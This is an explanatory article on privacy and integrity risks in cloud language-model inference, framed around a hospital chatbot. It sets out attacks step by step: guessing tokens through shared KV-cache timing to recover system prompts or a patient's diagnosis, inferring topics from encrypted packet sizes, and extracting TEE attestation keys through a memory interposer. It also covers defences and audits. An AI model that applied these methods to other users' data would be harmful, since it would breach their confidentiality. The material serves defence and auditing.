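A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for every token the GPU must read all the model's weights from its memory. A model with 7 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, and an Nvidia A100 reads about 1.5 terabytes a second, so reading the weights takes about 9 milliseconds per token. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the arithmetic for a token takes only about 0.045 milliseconds. Providers therefore use batching, in which the server handles several customers' requests together. With 16 requests, it reads the weights once, does 0.7 milliseconds of arithmetic and produces 16 tokens in almost the time it would need for one. Without batching, a provider would need many more GPUs.

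Providers also save money by not processing the same text twice. For each token in a prompt, the model calculates lists of numbers called keys and values, which it later uses to find relevant earlier text. The server stores them in the key-value cache. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts have the same keys and values up to the first token where they differ. Many servers therefore keep the cache after finishing an answer and reuse it for any later prompt with the same beginning.

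Suppose that 1,800 of the 2,000 tokens in each of the chatbot's prompts are the hospital's standing instructions. The 7-billion-weight model would need 90 milliseconds to process the whole prompt, but only about 10 if the instructions were already in the cache. Providers pass on some of the saving. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that OpenAI charges 90% less for cached input tokens on its GPT-5 models. At the $5 per million tokens assumed earlier, the same discount would cut the input charge for each question from 1 cent to 0.19 cents.

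### Confirming a guess piece by piece

The time saved can reveal what somebody else wrote. Suppose the provider keeps one cache for all its customers, and a clinic has just sent a prompt beginning "Write a referral for Anna Berg, who has melanoma". An attacker with an ordinary account who already knows or has worked out the first part can find the diagnosis:

1. The attacker sends "Write a referral for Anna Berg, who has eczema" and asks for an answer of only one token.
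2. They measure how long the token takes to arrive. The server has to calculate new keys and values for "eczema", which takes slightly longer than reusing old ones.
3. They try other conditions. When they reach "melanoma", the server already has everything it needs and answers sooner.
4. They keep "melanoma" and start guessing the next word.

Without the timing signal, the attacker would have to guess the whole text at once. If each of 20 tokens could be any of 1,000 candidates, there would be $1{,}000^{20} = 10^{60}$ possible texts. Confirming one token at a time takes at most

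$$20 \times 1{,}000 = 20{,}000$$

guesses, and about half that on average. An attacker can do much better by using another language model to suggest likely continuations.

### Two attacks in the laboratory

Song and colleagues tried this on SGLang, an open-source inference server, running on their own machine with two A100 GPUs. They targeted a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions that its developer puts before every conversation. With a single measurement, they recognised 88% of cached tokens and wrongly flagged 10% of uncached ones; with ten measurements, they recognised 99% and wrongly flagged 0.3%.

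The attacker's suggestion model, trained on a large public collection of similar prompts, needed an average of 5.57 guesses per recovered token. Each guess was measured repeatedly, so recovering a token took about 111 queries. Song and colleagues report a recovery accuracy of 89%, but this is not the share of each prompt they recovered. They attacked 200 prompts, and even the best 100 yielded an average of 11.58 tokens. The longest recovery was 81 tokens and took 10,260 queries.

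*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptPeek, an attack that uses the order of answers instead of small timing differences. SGLang's default scheduler first served the waiting request with the longest cached prefix. The attacker sent a group of guesses at another user's prompt between two groups of dummy requests. The answer to a correct guess came back before the answers to the second dummy group, while answers to wrong guesses came back after them.

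Wu and colleagues tested PromptPeek with the model Llama2-13B on one A100 GPU. They report success rates of 99% when the attacker knew the template and wanted the user's entries, 98% when the attacker wanted the template, and 95% with no prior knowledge. These rates count partial recoveries as successes. With no prior knowledge, the attack fully recovered 1,075 of 1,333 prompts (81%). An attacker who knew the template needed very few requests. In a prompt for calculating body mass index, 60 requests revealed the user's sex, age, weight and height.

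### What gets in the way

Both laboratory servers were easier targets than a busy commercial service. PromptPeek recovered less text once there were more than 200 simulated users, because their prompts pushed the victim's prompts out of memory. Each user sent 40 requests every three hours, so 200 users together sent less than one request a second. A large provider also has many servers, and the attacker's guess has to reach one that holds the victim's text.

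Cached text also expires. Providers say they keep it for between five minutes and 24 hours, according to *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026). At a rate limit of 500 requests a minute, the 10,260 queries in Song and colleagues' longest recovery would take more than 20 minutes. Their attacker could put the system prompt back in the cache at any time by sending the chatbot a message. An attacker cannot do this with a private message whose contents they do not know, so the hospital's standing instructions are easier to steal this way than a patient's question. The attacker's own guesses also enter the cache, so a repeated guess may get a fast response even if it is wrong.

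Many servers match text in blocks. vLLM uses blocks of 16 tokens, so an attacker who knows nothing about a block has to guess all 16 before seeing any difference. With 1,000 candidates for each token, that is $10^{48}$ possibilities. Blocks give much less protection when the attacker knows everything in a form except one entry. If they know every word of a medical referral except the diagnosis, they need only one guess per disease.

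Other customers' traffic adds noise to the difference in response time between cached and uncached prompts. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) measured this difference on a vLLM server in live use. The cached prompt was faster than the uncached one in 79% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This fell to 63% when two programs continuously sent additional requests. Abu Bakar does not recommend relying on busy servers as a defence.

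Sun and Xiao's attack detects whether a text is in a language model server's cache by measuring the requests queued behind a guess, rather than the speed of the guess itself. The server works in steps, each with room for a fixed number of tokens. It skips any part of the guess that is cached, so the requests behind it move up. On an idle server with an L40S GPU, skipping 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests in the queue finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. The attacker sends a quick burst of short requests around the guess and counts how many steps they take. In tests that replayed recorded commercial traffic on a vLLM server at up to half its capacity, one guess was enough to tell whether a text of at least 256 tokens was in the cache, with an advantage (the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms) of at least 0.98. The attacker must already have the long text being tested,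 and other customers' requests can spoil the test if they arrive during the burst.

### Audits of commercial services

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from a second account. They compared response times for the second prompt with those for new prompts, using 250 measurements of each kind. They reported caching only if the probability of a difference that large arising by chance was less than one in 100 million.

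Gu and colleagues found caching at eight providers. Seven of them shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model. The chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared a cache only within one organisation, as documented. The researchers could not reliably detect one additional cached token, so they could not extract prompts piece by piece as in the laboratory, but they could check whether somebody had recently sent a particular long text.

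Learning which document another user uploaded can be damaging even if the document is public. Song and colleagues built an application that summarised documents with DeepSeek's commercial model, then tested whether one user could tell which of 200 known documents another had uploaded. The test identified the correct document 89% of the time. A law firm's rival could use such a test to learn that the firm was studying a particular company's accounts.

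Gu and colleagues told the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations. The changes appear to have lasted. In November and December 2025, Fahey found no sharing between accounts at OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks when customers connected to them directly.

### Relays that undo the separation

Fahey again found cache sharing at all three providers when customers went through OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models. OpenRouter used its own account with each provider, so the provider treated all of OpenRouter's customers as one. Through OpenRouter, Fahey found another customer's text in the cache in every suitable test at Groq and in 4.8% of those at OpenAI. The sharing stopped when each customer supplied their own provider key. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after receiving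 access.

Some providers make the attack easier by stating in each response how many input tokens came from the cache. They include the count so that customers can check their discount, but it also lets an attacker see whether input was cached without measuring response times. Noise from other users does not affect the count.

The newest audit, *KeyPooling* (2026) by Sun, Cai and colleagues, found that the problem was still common. Of 28 model listings tested on OpenRouter, 12 let one account detect another's cached text, and these 12 carried 33.7% of the traffic the audit considered. Five open-source gateways had the same flaw when their customers shared a provider key. On one commercial route, the researchers recovered eight consecutive pieces of a planted secret. The secret was small, equivalent to eight choices among four options each, but its recovery shows that piece-by-piece recovery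 can work outside a laboratory.

Providers usually apply caching only when prompts share a long beginning, such as 1,024 tokens. Attackers can meet this minimum when they target popular coding assistants, which put the same public instructions before every user's request. All 17 sets of instructions that Sun, Cai and colleagues examined were long enough.

A relay cannot always fix this by opening more accounts. OpenAI separates caches by organisation, while Anthropic separates them by workspace and allows at most 100 workspaces per organisation. The hospital has the same problem on a smaller scale, because all its patients' questions reach the provider through one account. A patient could use the chatbot to test whether another patient had asked a particular question.

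### Reading the size of encrypted packets

An eavesdropper on the network can learn about a conversation without sharing a cache or even having an account. Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the text but barely changes its length:

$$\text{encrypted size} = \text{original size} + C$$

If the constant $C$ is 100 bytes and the chatbot sends "The mole looks benign" one word at a time, with each space attached to the word after it, the packets are 103, 105, 106 and 107 bytes long. Subtracting 100 gives the length of each piece. Some services sent the whole answer so far in every packet, which would make the sizes 103, 108, 114 and 121. The differences between consecutive sizes give the same lengths.

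Lengths alone do not identify the words, because different words, such as "normal" and "benign", can have the same number of letters. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to turn a sequence of lengths into a likely first sentence, and another to predict the sentences that followed. They used sample answers from the target assistant, since assistants tend to repeat stock phrases. The attack accurately reconstructed 29% of responses and identified the topic of 55%. It worked on traffic from OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and the researchers also listed services from Anthropic and Cloudflare as vulnerable. None of the vulnerable services padded its packets at the time.

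Sending several tokens together hides their individual lengths, but McDonald and Bar Or (2025) found in *Whisper Leak* that the pattern of packet sizes and delays could still reveal a conversation's topic. They trained classifiers to distinguish questions about the legality of money laundering from 11,716 unrelated questions. For 17 of 28 language models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure of how well they found the target questions while avoiding false alarms.

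McDonald and Bar Or also projected what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 was about the target topic. For 17 models, they estimate that an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. That projection is too confident, because a test with fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions would probably miss a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. Among a million conversations, 100 would be about money laundering, and the eavesdropper would find 5 to 20 of them. At that false alarm rate, the eavesdropper would also flag about 10 innocent people. A government that only wanted a list of people to investigate might accept that many false alarms.

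### What it costs to stop the leaks

The simplest defence against cache attacks is to give each customer a separate cache. vLLM supports this with a salt, a secret value that the server mixes into the label of a prompt's first block. Each block's label depends on the previous block's label, so blocks from customers with different salts never match, even if the customers send identical text.

Researchers disagree about how much separate caches reduce efficiency. Gu and colleagues expect them to keep most of the benefit of caching, because strangers rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. *CachePrune* (2026) argues that they drastically reduce reuse and take up more memory. The effect depends on how much text the customers' prompts share. A hospital and a law firm have little text in common, but thousands of programmers using the same coding assistant share several thousand tokens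 of instructions.

Sun, Cai and colleagues suggest sharing the public instructions and separating customers only after them. In their calculations, this raised costs by 1.7% to 2.5%. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) proposes a similar boundary. The hospital could get the same effect by placing a long random code, different for each patient, between its standing instructions and the patient's question. All patients would still share the 1,800 cached tokens, but nobody could test guesses about another patient's question without knowing that patient's code.

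Selective sharing tries to keep more of the benefit of a shared cache by isolating only sensitive text. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) does this with a system called SafeKV. According to Abu Bakar's summary, SafeKV stopped more than 94% of attacks on average. On a model with 235 billion weights, it reduced the added wait for the first token from 50.41% to 11.74%. Such a system has to recognise sensitive text, which is easier for a patient's name than for a public document that a law firm does not want others to know it is reading. Sun and Xiao found that the ownership labels in another selective system, *CacheSolidarity* (2026), created a new signal that attackers could read.

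Requiring longer matches makes guessing harder but doesn't prevent it. In a simulation by Song and colleagues, raising the minimum match from one token to four reduced the share of tokens recovered from 91.5% to 49.0% and more than doubled the queries needed per token.

A provider could also share the cache among all customers and delay the fast answers so that they look slow. Sun and Xiao show that this fails if the server uses the time it saved to start the next request earlier. Random delays can obscure the timing difference, but on an idle server they had to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per response to reduce the attacker's advantage to 0.1. Any speed or discount that customers gain from one another's text also lets them infer something about that text, so without leakage only the provider can benefit from sharing. For providers that need isolation, a separate salt for each group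 of people who trust one another is therefore a better choice than disguising a shared cache.

Packet sizes need different defences, because the eavesdropper is outside the service.

| Defence | Cost | What an eavesdropper can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Add random padding to each packet | More data to send | Timing and number of packets |
| Send tokens in groups | Text appears in bursts | Size and timing of each group |
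| Insert dummy packets | More data to send | A weaker version of the original pattern |
| Send the whole answer at once | Reader waits until it is finished | Total length and time taken |

McDonald and Bar Or tested the first three defences, and each made the attack less accurate without stopping it. Padding cannot hide timing, and the attack scored 84.0% using timing alone on one small GPT-4.1 model hosted by Microsoft, compared with 91.0% using packet sizes. Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models were harder to attack than most, possibly because they send tokens in larger groups.

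Several providers have adopted padding. Cloudflare added it in March 2024, after Weiss and colleagues' discovery, and OpenAI's streaming interface now includes a field of random characters that developers can turn off to save bandwidth. The hospital should leave the padding on. It could also stop streaming the chatbot's answers. They are about 500 tokens long, so at 50 tokens a second, patients would wait 10 seconds for the complete text. That delay is worth accepting, because streaming might let an employer who runs the office Wi-Fi work out that someone is asking about cancer.

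## Checking what a cloud provider does with data and models

Separate caches stop customers from testing guesses about one another's prompts, but the provider can still read every prompt. The hospital sends its chatbot's prompts to the provider and gets back text and a bill. It has to take the provider's word for who read the prompts, which model produced the answers and how many tokens the model used. The hospital could have checked all of this on its private server.

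A provider can save money by secretly quantising a model, although this changes some of its answers. A reseller can also secretly send requests to a cheaper model than the one on its price list. A model's step-by-step reasoning is even easier to misreport, because providers charge for its tokens but usually hide them. Zhou and colleagues report that hidden tokens often outnumber the answer's tokens by more than ten to one.

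At the prices assumed earlier, one exchange with the chatbot costs $0.0225. If the model also wrote 5,000 hidden reasoning tokens, the exchange would cost $0.1475. A provider that claimed 6,000 would overcharge by $0.025, which is more than the exchange costs without reasoning. At 500 questions a day, the hospital would overpay by about $4,560 a year.

### Defining service integrity

Service integrity means that the customer gets the contracted model and pays only for what the service used. Zhou and colleagues express this as two conditions that must hold for every request $x$:

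$$D\big(S(x), M^*(x)\big) \le \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad c(S,x) = \pi\big(\tau_S(x)\big)$$

$M^*$ is the contracted model and $S$ is the system that actually answers. A language model's output is partly random, so the first condition compares the probabilities that $M^*$ and $S$ assign to every possible answer, including any hidden reasoning. $D$ measures the difference, and $\epsilon$ allows for harmless variation, because the same weights can produce slightly different numbers on different GPUs. The second condition requires the charge $c$ to equal the published price $\pi$ for the number of tokens $\tau$ the service consumed.

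A provider that misreports the token count breaks the second condition, and one that makes the model produce useless hidden tokens breaks the first, even if it counts them honestly. The customer cannot detect either from a single answer, since good models sometimes give bad answers and the provider supplies the token count. Only seven of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues coded dealt with service integrity.

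### Testing answers against published weights

If a model's weights are public, customers can check for themselves whether a provider is serving the model it claims to. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected answers to the same prompts from a commercial API and from a reference copy of the model, then tested whether the two sets could have come from the same source.

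They compared answers position by position and counted the matches. Suppose the reference model answers a question with "the mole is benign" and then "the mole looks benign", which match in three of four words. The API answers "this mole is harmless" and "this mole looks harmless", which also match in three. Answers from different sources match in only 1.5 words on average. The test combines the three averages:

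$$\text{distance} = \bar{k}_{\text{reference}} + \bar{k}_{\text{API}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{between}} = 3 + 3 - 2 \times 1.5 = 3$$

If both sources were the same model, answers from different sets would match as closely as answers from the same set, and the distance would be close to zero. Two answers from each source are far too few to rule out chance. To see how large a distance chance can produce, the researchers repeatedly drew both sets from the reference model and calculated the distance each time.

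With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected a median of 77.4% of quantised or watermarked models, at a false alarm rate of 5%. It detected the mildest rounding, to 16 bits, much less often. Commercial APIs often return text without the underlying tokens, which also made changes harder to detect. Even then, the test always detected a switch to a completely different model, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, which it distinguished about three quarters of the time.

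In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 versions of four Llama models, sold by nine companies, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. Eleven versions differed from the weights Meta had released. The test's false alarm rate was at most 1%, so on average less than one of the 31 would be flagged by chance. Perplexity's versions failed every test, and its Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

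The 11 services that failed did not necessarily cheat, because a watermark or a mistake in the settings that control randomness would also change the answers, and a customer might not mind either of these. But only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication. The researchers also released their code so that others could repeat the test.

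A provider could also make substitution harder to detect by using the cheaper model for only some requests. If the cheaper model answers one request in ten, the average difference falls to a tenth. The test's distance is the square of that difference, so it falls to a hundredth, and the customer needs many more samples.

Outsiders have no reference weights for closed models such as GPT or Claude. The hospital could save some answers in January and compare them with new ones in June, which would show whether the model had changed but not whether it was the right model in January. *DiFR* (2025) describes a newer test that needs only one API answer per prompt, but it compares that answer with about 100 from a reference model, so it has the same limitation. Neither test can show whether the bill is correct or who reads the prompts.

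### How attestation works

Confidential computing addresses the problem of who can read the prompts. It uses trusted execution environments in server processors and GPUs to keep data secret from the company that runs the machine. Suppose the hospital rents a confidential virtual machine with a GPU and wants to run an open language model on it:

1. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's operating system and hypervisor never receive.
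2. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware calculates a measurement, which is a hash of the software it loads.
3. The hospital's computer sends a random number. The processor returns an attestation, a signed statement containing the measurement and that number, and the GPU signs one of its own.
4. The hospital's computer checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturers and that the measurement matches the software it expected.
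5. If everything matches, it sends the key to the patients' data, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can read it.

The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old attestation from when the machine ran only approved software. If the operator adds a program that copies prompts, the measurement changes and the hospital's computer withholds the key.

A model owner can use the same steps to protect its weights in a rented data centre. It stores the encrypted weights there and releases the key only to a virtual machine running approved software. The operator can then run the model but can't copy the decrypted weights. This doesn't stop customers from using the model's answers to copy it, or the operator from switching the machine off.

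Attestation can also help with service integrity. If the measurement covers the model's weights and the program that counts tokens, a customer can check that the provider is running the right versions of both. But a measurement only identifies software, so somebody still has to inspect that software for mistakes. Confidential computing doesn't automatically isolate customers who share a program from one another. Zhou and colleagues found no study that tested whether a protected language model server with a shared cache still leaks prompts through timing.

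### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple launched the best-known service of this kind in 2024, for requests too demanding for the models on its phones. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a phone checks that the attested software on a small group of servers appears in a public log, then encrypts each request so that only those servers can read it. Nobody can remove an entry from the log without detection, and Apple publishes the software for outsiders to inspect. The servers delete the request after answering and have no remote login, even for emergencies.

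Apple also tried to stop attackers from targeting particular users. A relay run by another company hides the phone's IP address, and the request's credential does not identify the user. An attacker who controlled one server could therefore read some requests but could not steer a particular person's requests to that server.

The servers originally used Apple chips in Apple's own data centres. In June 2026, Apple announced that it would also use Google's cloud, with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that phones will still accept only software that Apple has approved, and that the full set of protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says that Apple and Google also built an open-source version of the software that runs the host machines.

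Publishing software lets outsiders find mistakes but does not remove them. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in the program that sets up Apple's servers. The program unpacked archives without checking the file names inside, so a name containing "../" could place a file outside the intended folder. An attacker who controlled the set-up instructions could write files with full privileges and redirect some of the server's data to another machine. The researcher found the flaw using a test version of the system that Apple provides for finding such flaws, and received $150,000.

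### Google's and Meta's versions

Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. The system uses AMD's trusted execution environment for ordinary processors and Google's own hardened design for its AI chips. Google publishes hashes of the software, but the first release did not let outside experts inspect the attestations, according to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025). Google's systems checked each server and gave it a key, and phones accepted servers that held this key. Users therefore had to trust Google's checks more than Apple's users had to trust Apple's. Google said it would open the attestations to inspection in later releases.

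The security company NCC Group used ten consultants and 100 days of work to review selected parts of Google's Private AI Compute design (*Google Private AI Compute Review*, 2025). It found that timing in the relay could, under some conditions, reveal who had sent a request. Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many users makes the signal noisy, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). That is plausible for a busy service, but the attacks on shared caches worked despite some noise.

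Meta built Private Processing so that WhatsApp users could, for example, have a language model summarise their messages without letting Meta read them. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* reports that Meta also uses the system for Incognito Chat. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes a system that combines AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs. Two outside companies help run it, with Cloudflare keeping the log of approved software and Fastly running the relay, according to NCC Group's *Meta Whatsapp Message Summarization Service* (2025).

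Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 problems from a security review, eight of them serious. One was that nothing guaranteed an attestation was fresh, which is the purpose of the random number in step 3. Meta fixed most of the problems before launch, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws*. Meta's experienced engineers had built the system on suitable hardware and still made a basic mistake in using it, so buyers should ask for an outside review as well as an attestation.

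The hospital cannot move its chatbot to any of these three services, which run their owners' features, but it can rent similar hardware. Google Cloud, for example, offers confidential virtual machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs.

### What confidential GPUs cost

Encryption usually slows a GPU server only a little. Zhou and colleagues report that on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the overhead was below 7% for most language model queries and close to zero for larger models and longer texts.

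*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the newer B200 by running the same models on the same machine with protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1% to 3% of their throughput, but poorly configured ones lost 30% to 40%. At the rental price of $26,280 a year assumed earlier, a 3% loss costs the hospital about $790 a year and a 35% loss about $9,200.

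The large slowdowns came from communication between the main processor and the GPU, whose arithmetic was hardly any slower. Each instruction sent to the GPU crosses an encrypted channel and takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a simulated language model that sent about 181 instructions for each step of its answer, protection made a step 2.41 times as long. When the program recorded the instructions once and sent them as a single package, the step took only 1.04 times as long.

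Traffic between GPUs also needs encryption. A large model lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and 3% on eight, and training on eight GPUs lost 10% to 13%. Encryption also slows switching between models, because the weights must cross the encrypted link each time. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study in which unprotected machines switched models faster.

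Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in showing that the overhead is low, but they also published the unfavourable configurations. They did not measure start-up or attestation times, and they assumed the hardware was secure.

### Attacks on the memory bus

TEE.fail, an attack disclosed in October 2025, showed that this assumption fails when an attacker has physical access to the machine. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, put a small circuit board called an interposer between a memory module and its slot and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The equipment cost less than $1,000, while an earlier estimate for such a set-up was $170,000. The attacker also had to modify the host's operating system kernel so that the data they wanted went to the module being recorded. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writes that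 the attack takes three minutes.

The attack works because the encryption is deterministic: the same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same value. If an attacker sees the encrypted values 7A, C3 and 7A in turn at one address, they know that the original data was the same the first and third times, even though they cannot decrypt it.

That is enough to steal a signing key. For each signature, the processor chooses a secret number $k$ and works through it a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to select a value from a table. The researchers learned what each table value looked like when encrypted, then watched which ones the processor selected. This revealed $k$. The rest is arithmetic, because a signature consists of two public numbers, $r$ and $s$, that depend on $k$, the private key $d$ and the message's hash $h$:

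$$s = k^{-1}(h + r d) \bmod n \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = r^{-1}(s k - h) \bmod n$$

Here $n$ is a fixed public number. Everything on the right is now known, so one signature is enough to calculate the private key.

Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel key used to vouch for attestations from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They could then sign a false attestation for any computer. They also presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from someone else's machine as their own, which let them pass the check while running GPU programs without protection. On AMD processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine.

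Other attacks need different kinds of access. Battering RAM, from 2025, uses an interposer to make two memory addresses point to the same physical location (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). It targets the older DDR4 memory, according to The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025). In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that needs no extra hardware. The researchers exploited a flaw in how the chip's security processor decrypts its firmware, which let them run their own code on that processor and read the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys.

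| Attack | Access needed | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Interposer on DDR4 memory | Secrets from protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Interposer on DDR5 memory and a modified kernel | Intel attestation keys; secrets from AMD virtual machines |
| Attack on EPYC Milan | Software only | The seed for an AMD chip's attestation keys |

Intel and AMD do not promise protection against physical attacks, and SC Media reports that neither planned to issue a fix for TEE.fail. Intel has also said that it cannot change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update. An older Intel design for personal computers prevented this kind of attack by changing the encryption with every write, but it supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, while the server version supports up to a terabyte.

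The manufacturers' position is consistent, but it weakens the product's main selling point. Customers use confidential computing to avoid trusting the operator, yet they still have to trust the operator to keep people with interposers away from the machines. That trust is reasonable at a large cloud company with guarded buildings, where the technology still protects against remote intruders and most employees. It is much less reasonable with an unknown owner who rents out a few servers and can open the case.

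A stolen attestation key works even away from the machine it came from, so a dishonest operator could buy a server, extract its key and use it to pass off unprotected machines as protected ones. Customers can reduce this risk by accepting only specific processors known to be in secure buildings, and some services now do so. For its servers at Google, Apple keeps a ledger of approved hardware that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. It also requires attestations from at least two independent manufacturers for the most sensitive components, so forging Intel's alone would not be enough.

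### Calculating on data that nobody can read

Cryptography can hide a prompt without relying on a chip manufacturer. In secure multi-party computation, several computers each hold a piece of the data that is meaningless on its own. To multiply a secret 7 by 3, a customer could split it into 12 and −5 and send one number to each of two computers. They return 36 and −15, which the customer adds to get 21, and neither computer has seen the 7. Addition and multiplication by known numbers are this easy, but other steps in a language model, such as choosing which earlier words matter most, require the computers to exchange many messages.

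PUMA, the first such system to run a model with 7 billion weights, took about five minutes per token, according to Zhou and colleagues. At that speed, a 500-token answer from the hospital's chatbot would take almost 42 hours instead of 10 seconds. PUMA's security also depends on its three computers following the protocol. A later system, BumbleBee, needs only two parties and has also run a model of this size. In a review of work up to June 2026, Zhou and colleagues still put the slowdown from cryptographic inference at several orders of magnitude, so the method is not yet practical for a chatbot.

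A zero-knowledge proof lets a cloud provider prove that it ran a particular model correctly without revealing the weights, though the provider can still see the prompt. In 2022, one system took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by MobileNet, a small image classifier. A newer system, zkLLM, takes less than 15 minutes per proof for language models with up to 13 billion weights.

That is too slow for every answer but could be fast enough for spot checks. Suppose a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 10% of the hospital's questions, and the hospital demanded a proof for one randomly chosen answer each day. The chance of catching the provider within 30 days would be

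$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%$$

The provider would have to commit to its calculations before learning which answer the hospital would pick. The proof would also have to refer to a fixed fingerprint of the weights, and if the model were closed, the hospital could not tell whether that fingerprint belonged to the advertised model.

Faster methods provide less certainty. TOPLOC records hashes of a model's intermediate values as it runs, so a checker who repeats the calculation can detect a different model, prompt or numerical precision. CoIn checks bills for hidden reasoning tokens. It builds a tree of hashes from the tokens, which lets an auditor check their number without reading them all, and it tests whether they are relevant to the answer. In tests, it detected up to 94.7% of inflated bills, but it cannot confirm that the contracted model wrote the tokens.

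### Why customers cannot adopt these protections alone

Zhou and colleagues examined ten hardware and cryptographic protections against providers and found that customers could not adopt any of them without the provider's cooperation. A customer cannot turn on memory encryption in the provider's server, and a provider that returns only text gives the customer no attestation or proof to check.

Of the survey's 20 defences against providers, customers could use six on their own. One is the test by Gao and colleagues, and the other five change the prompt before it reaches the provider. The hospital could, for instance, replace "Anna Berg" with "Patient 1" and put the name back into the answer on its own computer. But the rest of the prompt can still identify the patient, as a question about the mayor's melanoma would in a small town. Removing more detail would make the answer less useful.

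| Method | Hides prompts from the provider | Checks the model | Checks hidden tokens | Works without the provider's help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | No | Yes, if the weights are public | No | Yes | Under $1 per audit in 2024 |
| Altering prompts | Partly | No | No | Yes | Less useful answers |
| Confidential computing | Yes, barring hardware attacks | If the measurement covers the weights | If it covers the token counter | No | About 1% to 7% of throughput when well configured |
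| Multi-party computation | Yes | Not if the computers break the rules | No | No | About 5 minutes per token with PUMA |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | No | Yes, against a fixed fingerprint | No | No | Under 15 minutes per proof with zkLLM |
| CoIn | No | No | Mostly | No | The provider must build the hash tree |

The hospital therefore has the most influence before it signs a contract, when it can still choose a provider that offers attestation. If an open model meets its needs, it can rent a confidential virtual machine and run the model itself. It would then know which weights it had loaded, and it would pay for the machine by the hour, so its bill would not depend on a count of hidden tokens. But it would have to keep the inference server patched.

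## Who is responsible for securing a deployment

Patching that inference server would be the hospital's job under shared responsibility, the cloud companies' rule for dividing security duties between a provider and its customers. The best-known version is the *Shared Responsibility Model* from AWS, Amazon's cloud company. AWS looks after security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, hardware, network and software that runs virtual machines. The customer looks after security "in" the cloud, meaning whatever it installs there and how it sets up the services it rents.

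AWS and the customer share some tasks. AWS repairs flaws in its own machines, while the customer patches the operating system and programs inside the customer's virtual machine. AWS supplies a firewall, but the customer decides which connections to let through.

For the most part, each party secures what it controls. The hospital cannot access the hypervisor to repair it, and it would not want AWS's engineers logging in to a machine that holds patients' photographs. However, as ITPro's *Shared fate vs shared responsibility* points out, customers cannot see how secure the underlying service is, and the provider cannot see how securely they use it. The division of responsibility also does not settle who pays for a mistake.

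### Rented machines, managed platforms and finished services

In 2011 NIST defined three types of cloud service, and providers still use them to divide responsibility for security between themselves and their customers. The table follows the definitions in Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*.

| Type | What the hospital might rent | Provider secures | Hospital secures |
|---|---|---|---|
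| Infrastructure as a service | A virtual machine with a GPU | Building, hardware, physical network | Operating system, inference server, network settings, data |
| Platform as a service | A service that runs the hospital's own classifier | All of that, and the operating system | Its model and code, data |
| Software as a service | A finished mole-checking program | Nearly everything | Accounts, devices, data |

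The customer is responsible for less in each successive row, but always for something. For example, AWS runs every layer of its storage service, but the customer still chooses who may open the files. If a hospital makes a folder of patients' photographs public, the hospital is responsible for the exposure, even if it manages no servers.

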